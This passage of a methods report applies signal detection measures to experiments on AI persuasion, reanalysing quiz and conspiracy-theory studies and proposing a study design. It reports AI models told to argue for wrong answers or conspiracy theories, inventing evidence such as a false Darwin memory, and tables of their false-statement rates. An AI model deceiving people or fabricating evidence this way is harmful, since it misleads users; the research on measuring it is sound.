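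Suppose an AI supports a false conclusion with ten statements, nine of them true, and a listener accepts the statements and the conclusion. Scoring by statement gives the listener nine hits and one false alarm, while scoring by conclusion gives only one false alarm. The safest rule is to score the truth of whatever people rated. If they rated the conclusion, its truth defines the signal, and the study records the accuracy of the supporting statements as a separate variable. Costello and colleagues checked both the conclusions and the supporting statements, so they could examine whether persuasion depended on false statements.

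The study also needs a rule for contested claims. When Costello and colleagues fact-checked the theories on a scale from 0 to 100, they classed scores below 40 as false and scores of 60 or above as true. By this rule, 91% of the theories were false, 2% were true and about 7% fell in between. A study of discernment should leave the in-between claims out of d′ and c and analyse them separately as a measure of influence. The raters should finalise their classifications before anyone sees the participants' answers, and record the date, because the evidence on some claims changes.

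Forcing doubtful claims into one category or the other can make people look less discerning than they are, because some claims will be mislabelled. The headline reader who believed 80% of true claims and 30% of false ones had a d′ of 1.37. If researchers had mislabelled one claim in ten of each kind, they would have measured rates of about 75% and 35%, and a d′ of 1.06. But if researchers leave contested claims out, their results apply only to settled questions, and much real persuasion concerns unsettled ones.

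### Matching the items

True and false claims should differ as little as possible in anything except truth. In *Gamified Inoculation Interventions Do Not Improve Discrimination Between True and Fake News*, Modirrousta-Galian and Higham (2023) reanalysed five papers on the games *Bad News* and *Go Viral!*. The largest dataset, from more than 13,000 players, had only five posts, of which the original researchers had made up the three false ones and taken the two true ones from world news. A player who noticed that some posts seemed invented could have sorted them without knowing anything about the events.

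Differences in difficulty between item sets are also larger than the effects of most interventions. In another of the reanalysed experiments, AUC before the game was 0.75 for one set of posts and 0.83 for another. If the researchers had given everyone the harder set before the game and the easier set after it, AUC would have risen by 0.08 even if the game had no effect. AUC rose by no more than 0.03 in any group that played a game. Researchers can solve this problem by randomly assigning claims to the earlier and later tests, separately for each person.

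Researchers can measure difficulty in advance. In *A Practical Guide to Doing Behavioral Research on Fake News*, Pennycook recommends pretesting and gives the example of a pretest of 224 true and false headlines. Jones and colleagues tested their 30 questions on 90 students, who were right 47% of the time on average, from 19% on the hardest question to 88% on the easiest. Hard questions leave plenty of room for persuasion, but they would work poorly for claim scoring, because people who do no better than chance have no discernment to lose.

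Researchers need to match the true and false claims on difficulty, the share of people who judge each claim correctly, rather than on plausibility, the share who believe it. If 60% of people in the pretest believe the true claims and 60% believe the false ones, the researchers have matched on plausibility and removed all discernment from the test. When the claims are matched on difficulty and 70% believe the typical true claim, 30% believe the typical false one. This matching sets c near zero at the start, so only later changes in c and differences between groups are informative.

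The study should include equal numbers of true and false claims that favour each political side. Otherwise myside bias can look like discernment. If most of the true claims suited the left and most of the false ones suited the right, left-wing participants would look discerning and right-wing participants would look gullible, even if neither group could tell true from false.

The number of claims each person should judge depends on whether the study is about individuals or groups. For somebody who believes 70% of true claims and 30% of false ones, a test with 20 true and 20 false claims estimates d′ with a standard error of about 0.42. With five of each, the standard error is about 0.83, nearly as large as the d′ of 1.05. The standard error of c is half as large in each case. Even 40 claims give only a rough picture of one person, though averages over several hundred people can be precise.

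The later test should use claims that participants have not seen. People remember their earlier answers, and claims they have seen before seem truer to them, so repeating claims could lower c even if the AI had no effect.

### Assigning the conditions

Researchers should randomly assign which side the AI argues, regardless of which side is true. This gives four kinds of conversation, in which the AI argues for a true claim, against a true claim, for a false claim or against a false claim. Liu and colleagues randomized the AI's side separately for each question, so every quiz taker received both good and bad advice.

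Costello and colleagues also randomly assigned the AI a side for each person. Nearly all the theories were false, so the AI was nearly always right when it argued against a theory and wrong when it argued for one. If people find it easier to adopt a new idea than to give one up, or the reverse, that difference would look like an effect of whether the AI was right. Including true claims removes this ambiguity because the AI is then sometimes right when it argues for a claim and wrong when it argues against one.

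Models do not always argue the side they are assigned. When Costello and colleagues required accurate arguments, the model complied in 99.5% of conversations where it had to argue against the theory but only 85.2% where it had to argue for it. Models may refuse most often on the least defensible theories, so dropping the refusals could make the theories argued for no longer comparable to those argued against. The main analysis should include every conversation, grouped by the side the model was assigned. For a second analysis, Costello and colleagues kept only conversations in which the model complied and would also have complied with the opposite instruction.

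A study arm without AI shows which changes would have happened anyway. Costello and colleagues left it out because earlier experiments of the same kind had found almost no change in people who chatted with an AI about something unrelated. Leaving it out is reasonable when measuring the average shift in a single belief, but riskier when measuring d′ and c, which practice and fatigue can alter. In the data that Modirrousta-Galian and Higham reanalysed, AUC rose from 0.84 to 0.86 in one group that had played no misinformation game, and another group became more doubtful.

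Participants should also judge some claims before they use the AI at all, to give a baseline the AI hasn't influenced. Many studies ask for an answer, show the AI's advice and ask again, treating the first answer as unaffected by AI. In *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI*, von Felten, Schöning and colleagues (2025) had 46 people diagnose fictitious patients this way. They noted that repeated use of the AI could influence the estimates people gave before seeing its advice on a new patient, so they included the trial number in their analysis. Answers given during AI use show how people respond to particular arguments, and a later test without AI shows whether their own judgment has changed.

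### Fixing the denominator

In advice scoring, a person's first answer, the AI's advice and the person's final answer can each be right or wrong, which makes eight combinations. Raees and Papangelis reviewed 22 studies and found no agreement on which combinations to count. Ten studies count all eight, and ten count only the four where the person's first answer conflicts with the advice. The other two sort all eight by whether the AI's influence helped or harmed.

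Von Felten and colleagues give a good reason to count only disagreements. When a person and an AI already agree, nobody can tell whether the person relied on the AI or on their own judgement. But counting only disagreements can reverse the sign of c. Across ten datasets, Berger and colleagues found that the AI was right in 77% of cases. It correctly disagreed with the person in 21% of all cases, and people took its advice in 34% of those disagreements. It wrongly disagreed in 13% of all cases, and people took its advice in 20% of those. The other figures below are new calculations from these pooled rates and assume, as Berger and colleagues' model does, that people keep their answer when the AI agrees with it.

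| Answers counted | Sides with the AI when it is right | Sides with the AI when it is wrong | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final answers, disagreements only | 34% | 20% | 0.43 | +0.63 |
| Final answers, all trials | 82% | 55% | 0.80 | −0.52 |
| First answers, all trials | 73% | 43% | 0.77 | −0.22 |

People look stubborn when only disagreements are scored but credulous when all trials are scored, because scoring all trials counts every case in which they happened to agree with the AI as siding with it. The last row scores people's first answers, which they gave before they saw the advice, so the advice could not have affected its negative c or its d′ of 0.77.

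Comparing the last two rows removes people's initial agreement with the AI. Advice changed c by −0.30 and d′ by only 0.03, so people became more inclined to side with the AI but hardly any better at telling when it was right. The result for all trials is therefore informative only when compared with first answers or with an arm without AI.

Counting only the trials where people first disagree with the AI answers the narrower question of when people abandon a view they already hold. One weakness is that people disagree with a correct AI only when they got the question wrong, so the trials that count differ from person to person. Another is that people sometimes change their answers without any advice. Jones and colleagues allowed for this by assuming that people who are certain never switch by chance and people with no confidence switch half the time. This gave an expected switching rate of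 40% for the unsure answers in their final conversations. A study arm in which people answer twice without AI would measure the rate directly.

For most studies, the better main analysis compares all trials in the AI arm with an arm without AI. A secondary analysis can look only at trials where the participant's first answer differed from the AI's advice. This isn't possible if the study shows the advice at the same time as the question, because participants then don't give an answer before seeing it.

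### Base rate, feedback, pay and instructions

Using equal numbers of true and false claims, and of right and wrong advice, gives reasonably precise estimates of both hit and false-alarm rates. But this mix is unlike ordinary life, so the response threshold measured in the experiment (c) doesn't measure credulity in general. These proportions should at least stay the same in the tests before and after AI use, since a change in the proportion of true claims would give people a reason to move their threshold.

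Feedback lets people discover the base rate. In some experiments but not others, Jones and colleagues told participants the right answer after each conversation, to find out whether people learn to distrust a bad advisor. A study that isn't testing this kind of learning should withhold the answers until the last test is over.

Payment can also move the threshold. Liu and colleagues paid quiz takers for correct answers, which gives people a reason to care about truth rather than pleasing the researchers. In a study with true and false claims, the bonus should be the same for accepting a truth as for rejecting a falsehood. If accepting a falsehood costs people more than rejecting a truth, the payment itself will make them more doubtful.

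What participants hear about the AI is itself a treatment. Liu and colleagues told participants that their partner's input "may or may not be helpful". Jones and colleagues went further and advised theirs to think critically. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) used a general warning that language models can have instructions to persuade or manipulate, and a specific warning that also named the side this AI would argue for. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) reports that disclosing persuasive intent reduces persuasion, but Salvi and colleagues found no reliable reduction when they warned shoppers and labelled the sponsored books. Because the effect of warnings is uncertain, everyone who talks to the AI should read the same neutral sentence, unless the study is testing the warning.

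Not telling participants that their partner is an AI achieves little. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, 98% of the participants who saw no AI label still recognised that they were talking to a chatbot. Researchers should tell participants at the end which of the AI's claims were false, whatever they told them at the start. Costello and colleagues followed each misleading conversation with a second one that corrected the false statements, and belief in the theory fell below its starting level. The correction must come after the last test so that it does not become part of the treatment.

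### A model design

A study could test whether arguing with an AI changes people's discernment, their credulity towards claims, or their credulity towards the AI. Half of its 800 participants would talk to an AI. The main outcomes would be the changes in claim d′ and c from the first test to the last, compared between the two arms. The secondary outcomes would be advice d′ and c over all trials.

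The researchers pretest 64 settled claims, 32 true and 32 false, with half of each kind favouring the left and half the right. For each participant, software randomly assigns the claims to the three stages while keeping truth and slant balanced. Participants answer on a six-point scale from "certainly false" to "certainly true", which gives an ROC curve and a yes-or-no answer. The scale has no midpoint, because a midpoint answer is neither belief nor disbelief. In one dataset with a midpoint, Berger and colleagues had to assign such answers to either side at random.

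In the arm without AI, people spend about as long as a conversation takes writing down their reasons, then answer again. The software still draws a side for each claim but shows it to nobody. How often people's answers agree with that hidden side is the baseline for advice scoring.

With 400 people in each arm, the study would have about an 80% chance of detecting a difference between arms of 0.16 in how much d′ changes, or 0.10 in how much c changes. This rough calculation assumes that people believe about 70% of true claims and 30% of false ones, and that the real changes have a standard deviation of 0.3 across people. The claims where a person's first answer disagrees with the AI would give much less information. If first answers are right 70% of the time, each person will disagree with the AI on about 5.6 of the 8 claims where it is wrong but only 2.4 of the 8 where it is right, so disagreements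 can be analyzed only for whole groups.

The design leaves out steering, which would need a further set of conversations in which the AI presents both sides evenly.

| Stage | Claims per person | AI arm (400 people) | Arm without AI (400 people) | What it measures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 24 (12 true, 12 false) | Judge alone | Judge alone | Starting claim d′ and c |
| During: first answer | 16 new (8 true, 8 false) | Judge alone | Judge alone | Which trials begin as disagreements |
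| During: discussion | The same 16 | AI argues for 4 true and 4 false claims, and against 4 true and 4 false claims, so it is right on 8 and wrong on 8 | Write down reasons; software draws a hidden side in the same proportions | Whether the AI kept to its side, and how accurate its statements were |
| During: final answer | The same 16 | Judge again | Judge again | Advice d′ and c; claim d′ and c for each combination of truth and AI side that supplies both rates |
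| After | 24 new (12 true, 12 false) | Judge alone | Judge alone | Later claim d′ and c |
| Debriefing | All 64 | Correct answers, with corrections of what the AI got wrong | Correct answers | Nothing; all tests are over |

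## Calculating the two changes and interpreting them

The analysis of a finished study starts from four acceptance rates: the shares of true and of false claims that people accepted with the AI, and the same two shares without it. Each pair of rates gives a d′ and a c, and the results of interest are the differences:

Δd′ = d′ (with AI) − d′ (without AI)

Δc = c (with AI) − c (without AI)

A positive Δd′ means better discernment, and a negative Δc means readier acceptance. The arithmetic is the same under advice scoring.

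Some people accept every true claim or no false ones, which makes z infinite. The correction described earlier changes only rates of exactly 0 or 1. An alternative, the log-linear rule, adjusts everyone's rates by adding 0.5 to the number of acceptances and 1 to the number of claims. A person who accepts 20 of 20 true claims then has a hit rate of 20.5/21, or 0.976. With either correction, we can't tell how discerning someone who makes no mistakes is. Under the log-linear rule, that person gets a d′ of 3.96 on a test with 20 true and 20 false claims, but only 2.77 on a test with five of each. The conditions should therefore have equal numbers of claims, or d′ may change even if discernment hasn't.

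Each estimate also needs an interval. The standard error of a z value is roughly the standard error of the rate divided by φ, the height of the bell curve at that point:

SE[z(H)] ≈ SE(H) / φ(z(H))

For one person who judged N true claims, SE(H) is √[H(1 − H)/N]. For a group, it is the standard deviation of people's individual rates divided by the square root of the number of people. The same steps give the standard error for F. Then

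SE(d′) = √(SE[z(H)]² + SE[z(F)]²)

and the standard error of c is half as large. For a change between two separate groups, square the two standard errors, add them and take the square root. The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the estimate.

These formulas treat hits and false alarms as unrelated, although the same people usually supply both. Researchers who have each person's answers can avoid this assumption by bootstrapping. They draw people at random from the sample, with replacement, and recalculate Δd′ and Δc. They repeat this a few thousand times and use the middle 95% of the results for each measure as its confidence interval.

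Some papers report bias as β instead of c, which can hide a strong lean. β equals e raised to the power d′ × c, so it stays close to 1 whenever d′ is close to 0, even if the lean is strong. *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (Yan, Jin and colleagues, 2026) is an example. In its experiment, 786 people worked in online groups of three, some of which included undisclosed AI agents, and then judged whether each teammate was an AI. They said "AI" for 31.7% of the AI teammates and 27.6% of the human ones, so d′ was only 0.12. The paper reports a β of 1.065 and describes the lean towards "human" as slight. The same rates give a c of +0.54, or +0.37 without the "not sure" answers, so people were quite reluctant to say "AI".

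### A quiz with right and wrong advice

The quiz experiment by Liu and colleagues suits these calculations because each quiz taker received both right and wrong advice. The first version of the paper, by Schoenegger, Salvi and colleagues (2025), was titled *Large Language Models Are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Human Persuaders*.

The experiment involved 1,242 people in the United States, some as quiz takers and some as persuaders. The analysis covers 180 people who took the quiz alone, 354 who chatted with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 353 who chatted with a human persuader. The quiz had ten questions of three types. Trivia questions were statements to mark true or false. "Illusion" questions paired the right answer with an invented one. For example, one asked whether the longest river in South America is the Amazon or the "Oiticica". Forecasting questions asked about events two weeks away,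 such as whether New York would be warmer than on the day of the quiz.

Persuaders knew the right answers to the trivia and illusion questions, but for forecasts they saw only the recent trend. Claude's instructions described the task as a consensual role-play in which it could lie. In one conversation it claimed that Darwin had sailed on the *Endeavour* and that it remembered this from a history of science class. The most accurate quiz takers and the most successful human persuaders each received a bonus of £10, twice the basic fee.

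The table starts from the published accuracy rates. The share of wrong advice that people followed is 100% minus their accuracy when the persuader argued for the wrong answer. The values of d′ and c are new calculations.

| | Accuracy when persuader argues for right answer | Accuracy when persuader argues for wrong answer | H | F | Advice d′ | Advice c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solo | 70.2% (no persuader) | 70.2% (no persuader) | 0.702 | 0.298 | 1.06 | 0 |
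| Claude | 82.4% | 55.1% | 0.824 | 0.449 | 1.06 | −0.40 |
| Human persuader | 78.0% | 62.4% | 0.780 | 0.376 | 1.09 | −0.23 |

For Claude, the z values are 0.931 and −0.128, so d′ is 0.931 + 0.128 = 1.06 and c is −(0.931 − 0.128)/2 = −0.40. For the solo row, we again assume a persuader who writes nothing. This assumption makes c zero, so the row is only a reference point.

Both kinds of persuader made people readier to side with them, and neither noticeably changed how well people separated right advice from wrong. The standard deviations published with the accuracy rates give approximate intervals:

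| Comparison | Δd′ (95% interval) | Δc (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude minus solo | 0.00 (−0.19 to 0.19) | −0.40 (−0.46 to −0.34) |
| Human minus solo | +0.03 (−0.17 to 0.22) | −0.23 (−0.29 to −0.17) |
| Claude minus human | −0.03 (−0.20 to 0.14) | −0.17 (−0.26 to −0.09) |

The shifts in c are far too large to be due to chance. The intervals for Δd′ still include modest changes in either direction: a change of 0.19 would raise or lower an unbiased person's accuracy by about three percentage points. To conclude that discernment did not change, a researcher should decide in advance which changes are small enough to ignore.

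Claim scoring gives very different results for the same answers. If people have no general preference for either answer, d′ for separating right answers from wrong ones is 2z(accuracy). It is 1.06 for people working alone. It falls to 0.26 when Claude argues for the wrong answer and to 0.63 when a human does. When the persuader argues for the right answer, it rises to 1.86 with Claude and 1.54 with a human. So people who heard only Claude's misleading arguments would lose most of their ability to find the right answer, even though they would be as able as before to tell its good advice from its bad.

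Claude 3.5 Sonnet is now an old model, and Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) report in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* that AI now beats experts at persuasion too. The quiz results are therefore a poor guide to how far a current model would move c.

### Two sets of scores that disagree

The compliance rates that Liu and colleagues published for right and wrong advice do not equal H and F, although they should. People complied with Claude on 88.6% of the questions where it was meant to argue for the right answer, but only 82.4% of their answers to those questions were right. For human persuaders, the figures are 85.1% and 78.0%.

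Most of this gap comes from the forecasts. Accuracy is scored against what happened two weeks later, while compliance is scored against the recent trend, because the persuaders had nothing else to go on. The trend was wrong for 4 of the 18 questions. The published rates with and without forecasts imply that people endorsed the trend about 78% of the time when Claude argued for it. If they were equally likely to do so whether or not the trend would hold, about 65% of those forecasts were right. Forecasts made up a third of the quiz, so scoring them by outcome would lower the 88.6% to about 84.5%, which explains roughly four of the six points in the gap.

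Without forecasts, accuracy and compliance should agree exactly, but a smaller gap remains. For human persuaders, the compliance rates imply accuracy of 89.8% with right advice and 71.8% with wrong advice. The reported figures are 85.4% and 68.5%, both about 95% of the implied values. Unanswered questions could produce this pattern if they counted as wrong in one score and were left out of the other. This is only a guess, because the paper describes both scores as averages over answered questions.

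Recalculating d′ and c from each set of rates shows how much the choice matters.

| Rates used | Solo d′ | Claude d′ | Claude c | Human d′ | Human c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, all questions | 1.06 | 1.06 | −0.40 | 1.09 | −0.23 |
| Compliance, all questions | not published | 1.31 | −0.55 | 1.42 | −0.33 |
| Compliance, without the 12 easiest questions | not published | 1.04 | −0.53 | 1.18 | −0.35 |
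| Accuracy, without forecasts | about 1.5 | about 1.6 | about −0.6 | 1.54 | −0.29 |
| Compliance, without forecasts | not published | 1.81 | −0.65 | 1.84 | −0.35 |

The approximate figures come from differences that Liu and colleagues rounded to whole percentage points. In every row, people sided with Claude more readily than with human persuaders, while d′ differed between the two by 0.14 at most. A follow-up experiment fits the same pattern. It had 559 participants, 374 of whom chatted with a different model, DeepSeek v3. On trivia and illusion questions, they followed DeepSeek's right advice 91.9% of the time and its wrong advice 34.7% of the time, which gives a d′ of 1.79 and a c of −0.50. People went along with DeepSeek, Claude and the human persuaders at different rates, but separated right advice from wrong about equally well in all three cases.

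The comparison with people working alone is less reliable. Comparing Claude's compliance-based d′ of 1.31 with the solo value of 1.06 doesn't show that persuasion improved discernment, because the same conversations give 1.06 when scored by accuracy. But if unanswered questions caused the remaining gap, and solo quiz takers answered everything, the fairest comparison would be between 1.81 and about 1.5. Discernment would then have improved with both kinds of persuader. That would not be very surprising, since people in the chat groups had to spend at least two minutes on each question, while solo quiz takers could move on after 20 seconds. Persuasion clearly lowered c, and there is no sign that it harmed advice discernment. We would need the individual answers to tell whether it improved discernment.

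### The same analysis as a regression

A probit regression, which predicts the z value of the probability of acceptance, estimates both changes at once:

z(probability of accepting) = β₀ + β₁ · truth + β₂ · AI + β₃ · truth · AI

The variable truth is +0.5 for a true claim and −0.5 for a false one, and the variable AI is 1 with the AI and 0 without it. Without the AI, the equation gives z(H) = β₀ + β₁/2 and z(F) = β₀ − β₁/2, so their difference is β₁ and their average is β₀. Adding the AI raises the average by β₂ and the difference by β₃.

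| Coefficient | Meaning | Value in the quiz (Claude against solo, advice scoring) |
|---|---|---|
| β₀, intercept | −c without AI | 0 |
| β₁, truth | d′ without AI | 1.06 |
| β₂, AI | −Δc | +0.40 |
| β₃, truth × AI | Δd′ | 0.00 |

A positive β₂, the coefficient on the AI term, means that people accept more, so c has fallen. If a researcher codes truth as 1 and 0 instead, β₂ becomes the change in z(F), which equals −Δc only if discernment has not changed. For a before-and-after study with a control group, the regression also needs a term for the stage and its interactions. The AI × stage term is then the extra change in c in the AI group, with the sign reversed, and the truth × AI × stage term is the extra change in d′.

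Liu and colleagues ran a similar regression, predicting whether each answer was correct, but didn't interpret it in these terms. They found that the log odds of a correct answer were higher with right advice than with wrong advice, by 1.531 for Claude and 0.909 for human persuaders. Dividing these differences by about 1.7 converts them to z units, in which they equal −2c in signal detection theory. This gives a c of about −0.45 for Claude and −0.27 for humans, close to the values calculated from average accuracy.

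### Why averaging over people goes wrong

Researchers who don't use a regression usually either pool everyone's answers or calculate d′ for each person and average the results. Pooling makes people look less discerning than they are if their thresholds differ. Suppose everybody has a d′ of 1.5, but half have a c of −0.75 and half have a c of +0.75. The first half accept 93% of true claims and 50% of false ones, and the second half accept 50% of true claims and 7% of false ones. The pooled rates are about 72% and 28%, which give a d′ of 1.15. If an AI made some people more trusting and others more suspicious, pooled discernment would fall even though nobody's discernment had changed.

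Averaging individual values of d′ avoids this problem but works badly when each person answers few questions. Yan and colleagues found an average individual d′ of −0.01 and concluded that their sample contained no minority of good detectors. However, each person judged only two teammates, which is too few to tell a skilled detector from a lucky one, and in the all-human groups neither teammate was an AI.

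A multilevel regression estimates the group averages and how much people differ at the same time. It pulls each person's values towards the group's, most strongly for people with few answers, so someone with five hits out of five needs no correction. Zloteanu and Vuorre (2024) recommend this approach for research on lies in *A Tutorial for Deception Detection Analysis*. They also stress differences between speakers, because some people look honest and others dishonest whether or not they are lying. Similarly, some claims seem more believable than others whether or not they are true.

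Their accompanying notebook, Vuorre and Zloteanu (2023), *A tutorial for deception detection analysis*, shows how much this matters. It uses a synthetic copy of real data in which 106 people judged 40 videos, half of them lies. Averaging over people gives a d′ of 0.01, with a 95% interval from −0.09 to 0.10, which seems to rule out all but the slightest ability to detect lies. A multilevel model that also allows for differences between videos gives almost the same estimate, 0.00, but its interval is four times as wide, from −0.38 to 0.37. This wider interval applies to videos of this kind in general, rather than only to these 40. The intervals given earlier for the quiz ignore differences among its 54 questions, so they too apply only to those questions.

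For a study that assigns each person to one condition but uses the same claims in both, the model in the notation of the R statistical software is:

`accept ~ truth * ai + (1 + truth | person) + (1 + ai | claim)`

The first bracket lets threshold and discernment vary by person, and the second lets believability and the AI's effect on it vary by claim.

### Ratings and curves of unequal width

Ratings contain more information than yes-or-no answers. On a six-point scale from "certainly false" to "certainly true", the five boundaries between ratings give five points on the ROC curve. The area under the curve (AUC) equals the average score across all pairs of one true and one false claim, where a pair scores 1 if the true claim has the higher rating, ½ for a tie and 0 otherwise. If four true claims receive ratings of 6, 5, 5 and 3 and four false ones receive 4, 3, 2 and 1, the 16 pairs score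 a total of 14.5, so AUC is 0.91. Unlike the difference between average ratings, AUC hardly depends on how people use the scale.

AUC measures only discernment, so a study that uses ratings also needs a measure of bias. The simplest is c at the middle boundary of the scale, and a fuller one uses all the boundaries. *Signal detection theory, the approach of choice* compared methods for analysing two-choice experiments with confidence ratings and found that area-based measures of both bias and sensitivity were the most consistent. It also found that bias was larger when measured over the whole ROC curve than at the yes-or-no boundary, so a study that uses only that boundary may underestimate bias.

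The formulas for d′ and c assume that the two bell curves are equally wide, and ratings also let you check this. If you plot z(H) against z(F) for the five boundaries, the points should fall roughly on a straight line. The line's slope is the width of the false-claim curve divided by the width of the true-claim curve, so a slope of 1 means equal widths.

Unequal widths can make a change of threshold look like a change in discernment. Suppose felt truthfulness has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 for false claims, and that both are 1.25 for true claims. With the threshold at 1, z(H) is 0.2 and z(F) is −1, so d′ is 1.2. If an AI persuades people to lower the threshold to 0, z(H) becomes 1 and z(F) becomes 0, so d′ falls to 1.0. Neither distribution has changed, and the area under the full ROC curve (AUC) is still 0.78. When the slope clearly differs from 1, researchers should compare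 AUC between conditions or fit a model that estimates the two widths separately.

### What a shift in c can mean

A fall in c, as noted earlier, does not show whether people lowered their threshold or claims came to feel truer. Two equations make the ambiguity exact. Suppose the AI makes true claims feel truer by a and false claims feel truer by b, and people raise their threshold by t (a negative t means that they lower it). If the widths of the curves stay the same, then

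Δd′ = a − b

Δc = t − (a + b)/2

There are three unknowns and only two equations, so we cannot tell from the data how much of a shift in c comes from the threshold. Even an AI that only helps people recognise truths lowers c. If true claims feel 0.40 truer and nothing else changes, d′ rises by 0.40 and c falls by 0.20. So c can fall while d′ rises even if people have not relaxed their standards.

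Psychologists have made this mistake with visual illusions. When two discs cross on a screen, people are more likely to see them bounce off each other if a sound plays as they meet. One group of researchers found that the sound changed c but not d′, and concluded that it affected people's decisions and not what they saw. Witt, Taylor and colleagues showed in *Signal detection measures cannot distinguish perceptual biases from response biases* (2015) that this does not follow. They simulated the Müller-Lyer illusion, in which arrow-like tails make a line look longer or shorter. Ten simulated observers judged whether lines were long or short, always using a threshold of 6 cm. The tails changed only how long the lines appeared, yet c shifted and d′ did not. When Witt and colleagues instead moved the threshold and kept the apparent lengths the same, they got similar values of c and d′.

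Witt and colleagues make an exception for experiments in which the signal is either present or absent and the bias affects only the signal. In their view, c then reflects only decisions. By the equations above, however, c still moves by half the shift in the signal curve, because it measures the threshold from the midpoint between the curves. z(F) does not change. This matters for persuasion if an AI strengthens the case for truths without affecting the case for falsehoods.

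A c of −0.40 on the quiz is compatible with at least two kinds of people. One person who hears that Darwin sailed on the *Endeavour* may come to believe it. Another may still think it was the *Beagle* but suppose that the partner probably knows better. Both choose the wrong answer, but the second does so out of trust in the partner, without changing their belief about Darwin.

Additional measures can help to separate these possibilities.

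When people earn bonuses for correct answers, agreeing out of politeness can cost them money. Since c fell in the quiz despite the bonuses, politeness probably isn't the whole explanation. But a quiz taker who thinks the partner is usually right has a financial reason to follow its advice without being convinced by any particular argument. A study could randomly vary the penalty for accepting a false claim. As the penalty grows, people should raise their threshold, but how true the claims seem to them should stay about the same.

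Confidence ratings can help show whether people have become more willing to accept claims or whether the claims feel truer to them. If people only lower the boundary between "probably false" and "probably true", the extra acceptances should be hesitant, and the share of claims rated "certainly true" should not rise. If claims feel truer, that share should rise as well. The test fails if people shift every boundary by the same amount, because the ratings would then look the same as if every claim felt truer by that amount. In the quiz, average confidence was 66.5% for people working alone, 75.3% with a human persuader and 78.9% with Claude, so people did more than hesitantly accept the advice. Half the advice was wrong, and average accuracy did not improve with confidence. Maniscalco and Lau's *Signal Detection Theory Analysis of Type 1 and Type 2 Data* offers a related measure, meta-d′, of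 how well confidence tracks accuracy, independently of response bias.

Testing people again some weeks later, without the AI, removes any pressure to agree with a partner who is present. A shift that persists is good evidence that their beliefs changed, but one that disappears is harder to interpret, because people may have believed the claim and then forgotten the argument. Liu and colleagues measured only immediate answers.

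Witt and colleagues recommend combining signal detection with indirect and behavioural measures. Someone who truly believes that Darwin sailed on the *Endeavour* should also make mistakes on related questions that the AI never discussed, such as which ship carried him to the Galápagos. They should be willing to bet on their answer and see less need to look it up.

The problem is harder in animal research because animals can't report how confident they are. *Rewarding animals based on their subjective percepts* concludes that a simple two-choice task cannot divide a shift into perceptual and decision biases, but that linked conditions can if they affect the two differently. A persuasion study can do the same by independently varying the strength of the AI's arguments and the penalty for accepting a false claim. If c falls when only the arguments get stronger, they have probably changed how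 true the claims feel. A rise in c when only the penalty increases probably reflects a change in the threshold.

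## Reading experiments in which AI argues for a side

The quiz experiment could separate discernment from credulity because every participant received both right and wrong advice. In three other sets of experiments, an AI argued for or against a conspiracy theory, for one answer to a reasoning question, or for a sponsored book. None of these gives both a hit rate and a false-alarm rate as directly as the quiz does, so their main figures need more careful interpretation.

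### Conspiracy theories argued both ways

Costello and colleagues asked 3,996 Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. Only people who rated its truth between 25 and 75 on a 0-to-100 scale took part. A language model then argued for or against the theory in a short written conversation, and people rated the theory again. Study 1 used a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o with its safeguards removed, and Study 2 used the standard version. Study 3 used the standard version with instructions to make only accurate arguments. The instructions in the other three studies allowed the model to invent evidence.

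| Study and model | Belief after AI argued for the theory | Belief after AI argued against it | False statements when arguing for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: GPT-4o without safeguards | +13.6 | −12.1 | 26.5% |
| 2: standard GPT-4o | +11.9 | −12.9 | 22.8% |
| 3: GPT-4o told to be accurate | +4.6 | −11.0 | 5.9% |
| 4: Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 | 40.7% |
| 4: Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 | 82.1% |
| 4: Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 | 88.6% |

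In Studies 1 and 2, the difference in size between the rise and the fall in belief could easily be due to chance. In Study 4, Claude changed beliefs more when it promoted the theories than when it debunked them, and the reverse was true for Gemini. Making more false statements did not obviously raise belief more, since Gemini made them twice as often as Claude and raised belief less.

Claim scoring can't give a d′ here. Each person rated a single theory, and 91% of the theories were false. Only 2% were true, so only about 80 people rated a true theory, and they were spread across four studies and both sides of the argument. The results therefore show how an AI changes belief in false theories, but not in true ones. This means we can't tell whether a debunking conversation makes people better at recognising bad theories or makes them doubt anything that contradicts an official account.

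There is some evidence that AI debunking does not work by making people doubt everything. Costello, Rabb and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models*, ran debunking conversations days after the attempt to assassinate Donald Trump in July 2024 and the killing of the activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025. Unlike the four studies above, these two experiments had a control group that chatted with the AI about an unrelated topic. Debunking lowered people's belief in their own conspiracy theory by about 7 points more than the unrelated chat did. General doubt should also have lowered trust in the official explanation, but that trust rose by 5 points in the Kirk experiment and did not change reliably in the Trump experiment, where there was hardly an official explanation to trust.

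The same people later answered questions about new events, with mixed results. Two months after the first Trump conversation, those who had heard the debunking had about half the odds of believing that only a select few would ever know the truth about a second attempt on his life. A month after the Kirk conversation, debunking had made no difference to conspiracy beliefs about a Michigan church shooting, though belief in general conspiracy claims was 3 points lower. In Study 1 of the larger set, promoting one theory also raised belief in undiscussed theories, and debunking one lowered it. Spillover in both directions seems to reflect a change in how readily people accept conspiracy claims more than an improvement in how well they judge them.

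Advice scoring is more informative, because the AI was nearly always right when it argued against a theory and nearly always wrong when it argued for one. If people could tell good advice from bad, they should have moved further towards the AI when it debunked a theory than when it promoted one. The published intervals for Study 1 imply that individual shifts had a standard deviation of roughly 24 points after debunking and 17 after promotion. If both sets of shifts are normally distributed, a random person from the debunking group moved further towards the AI than one from the promotion group about 48% of the time. This rough calculation, which is new to this report, gives an AUC of 0.48, where 0.5 means no discernment.

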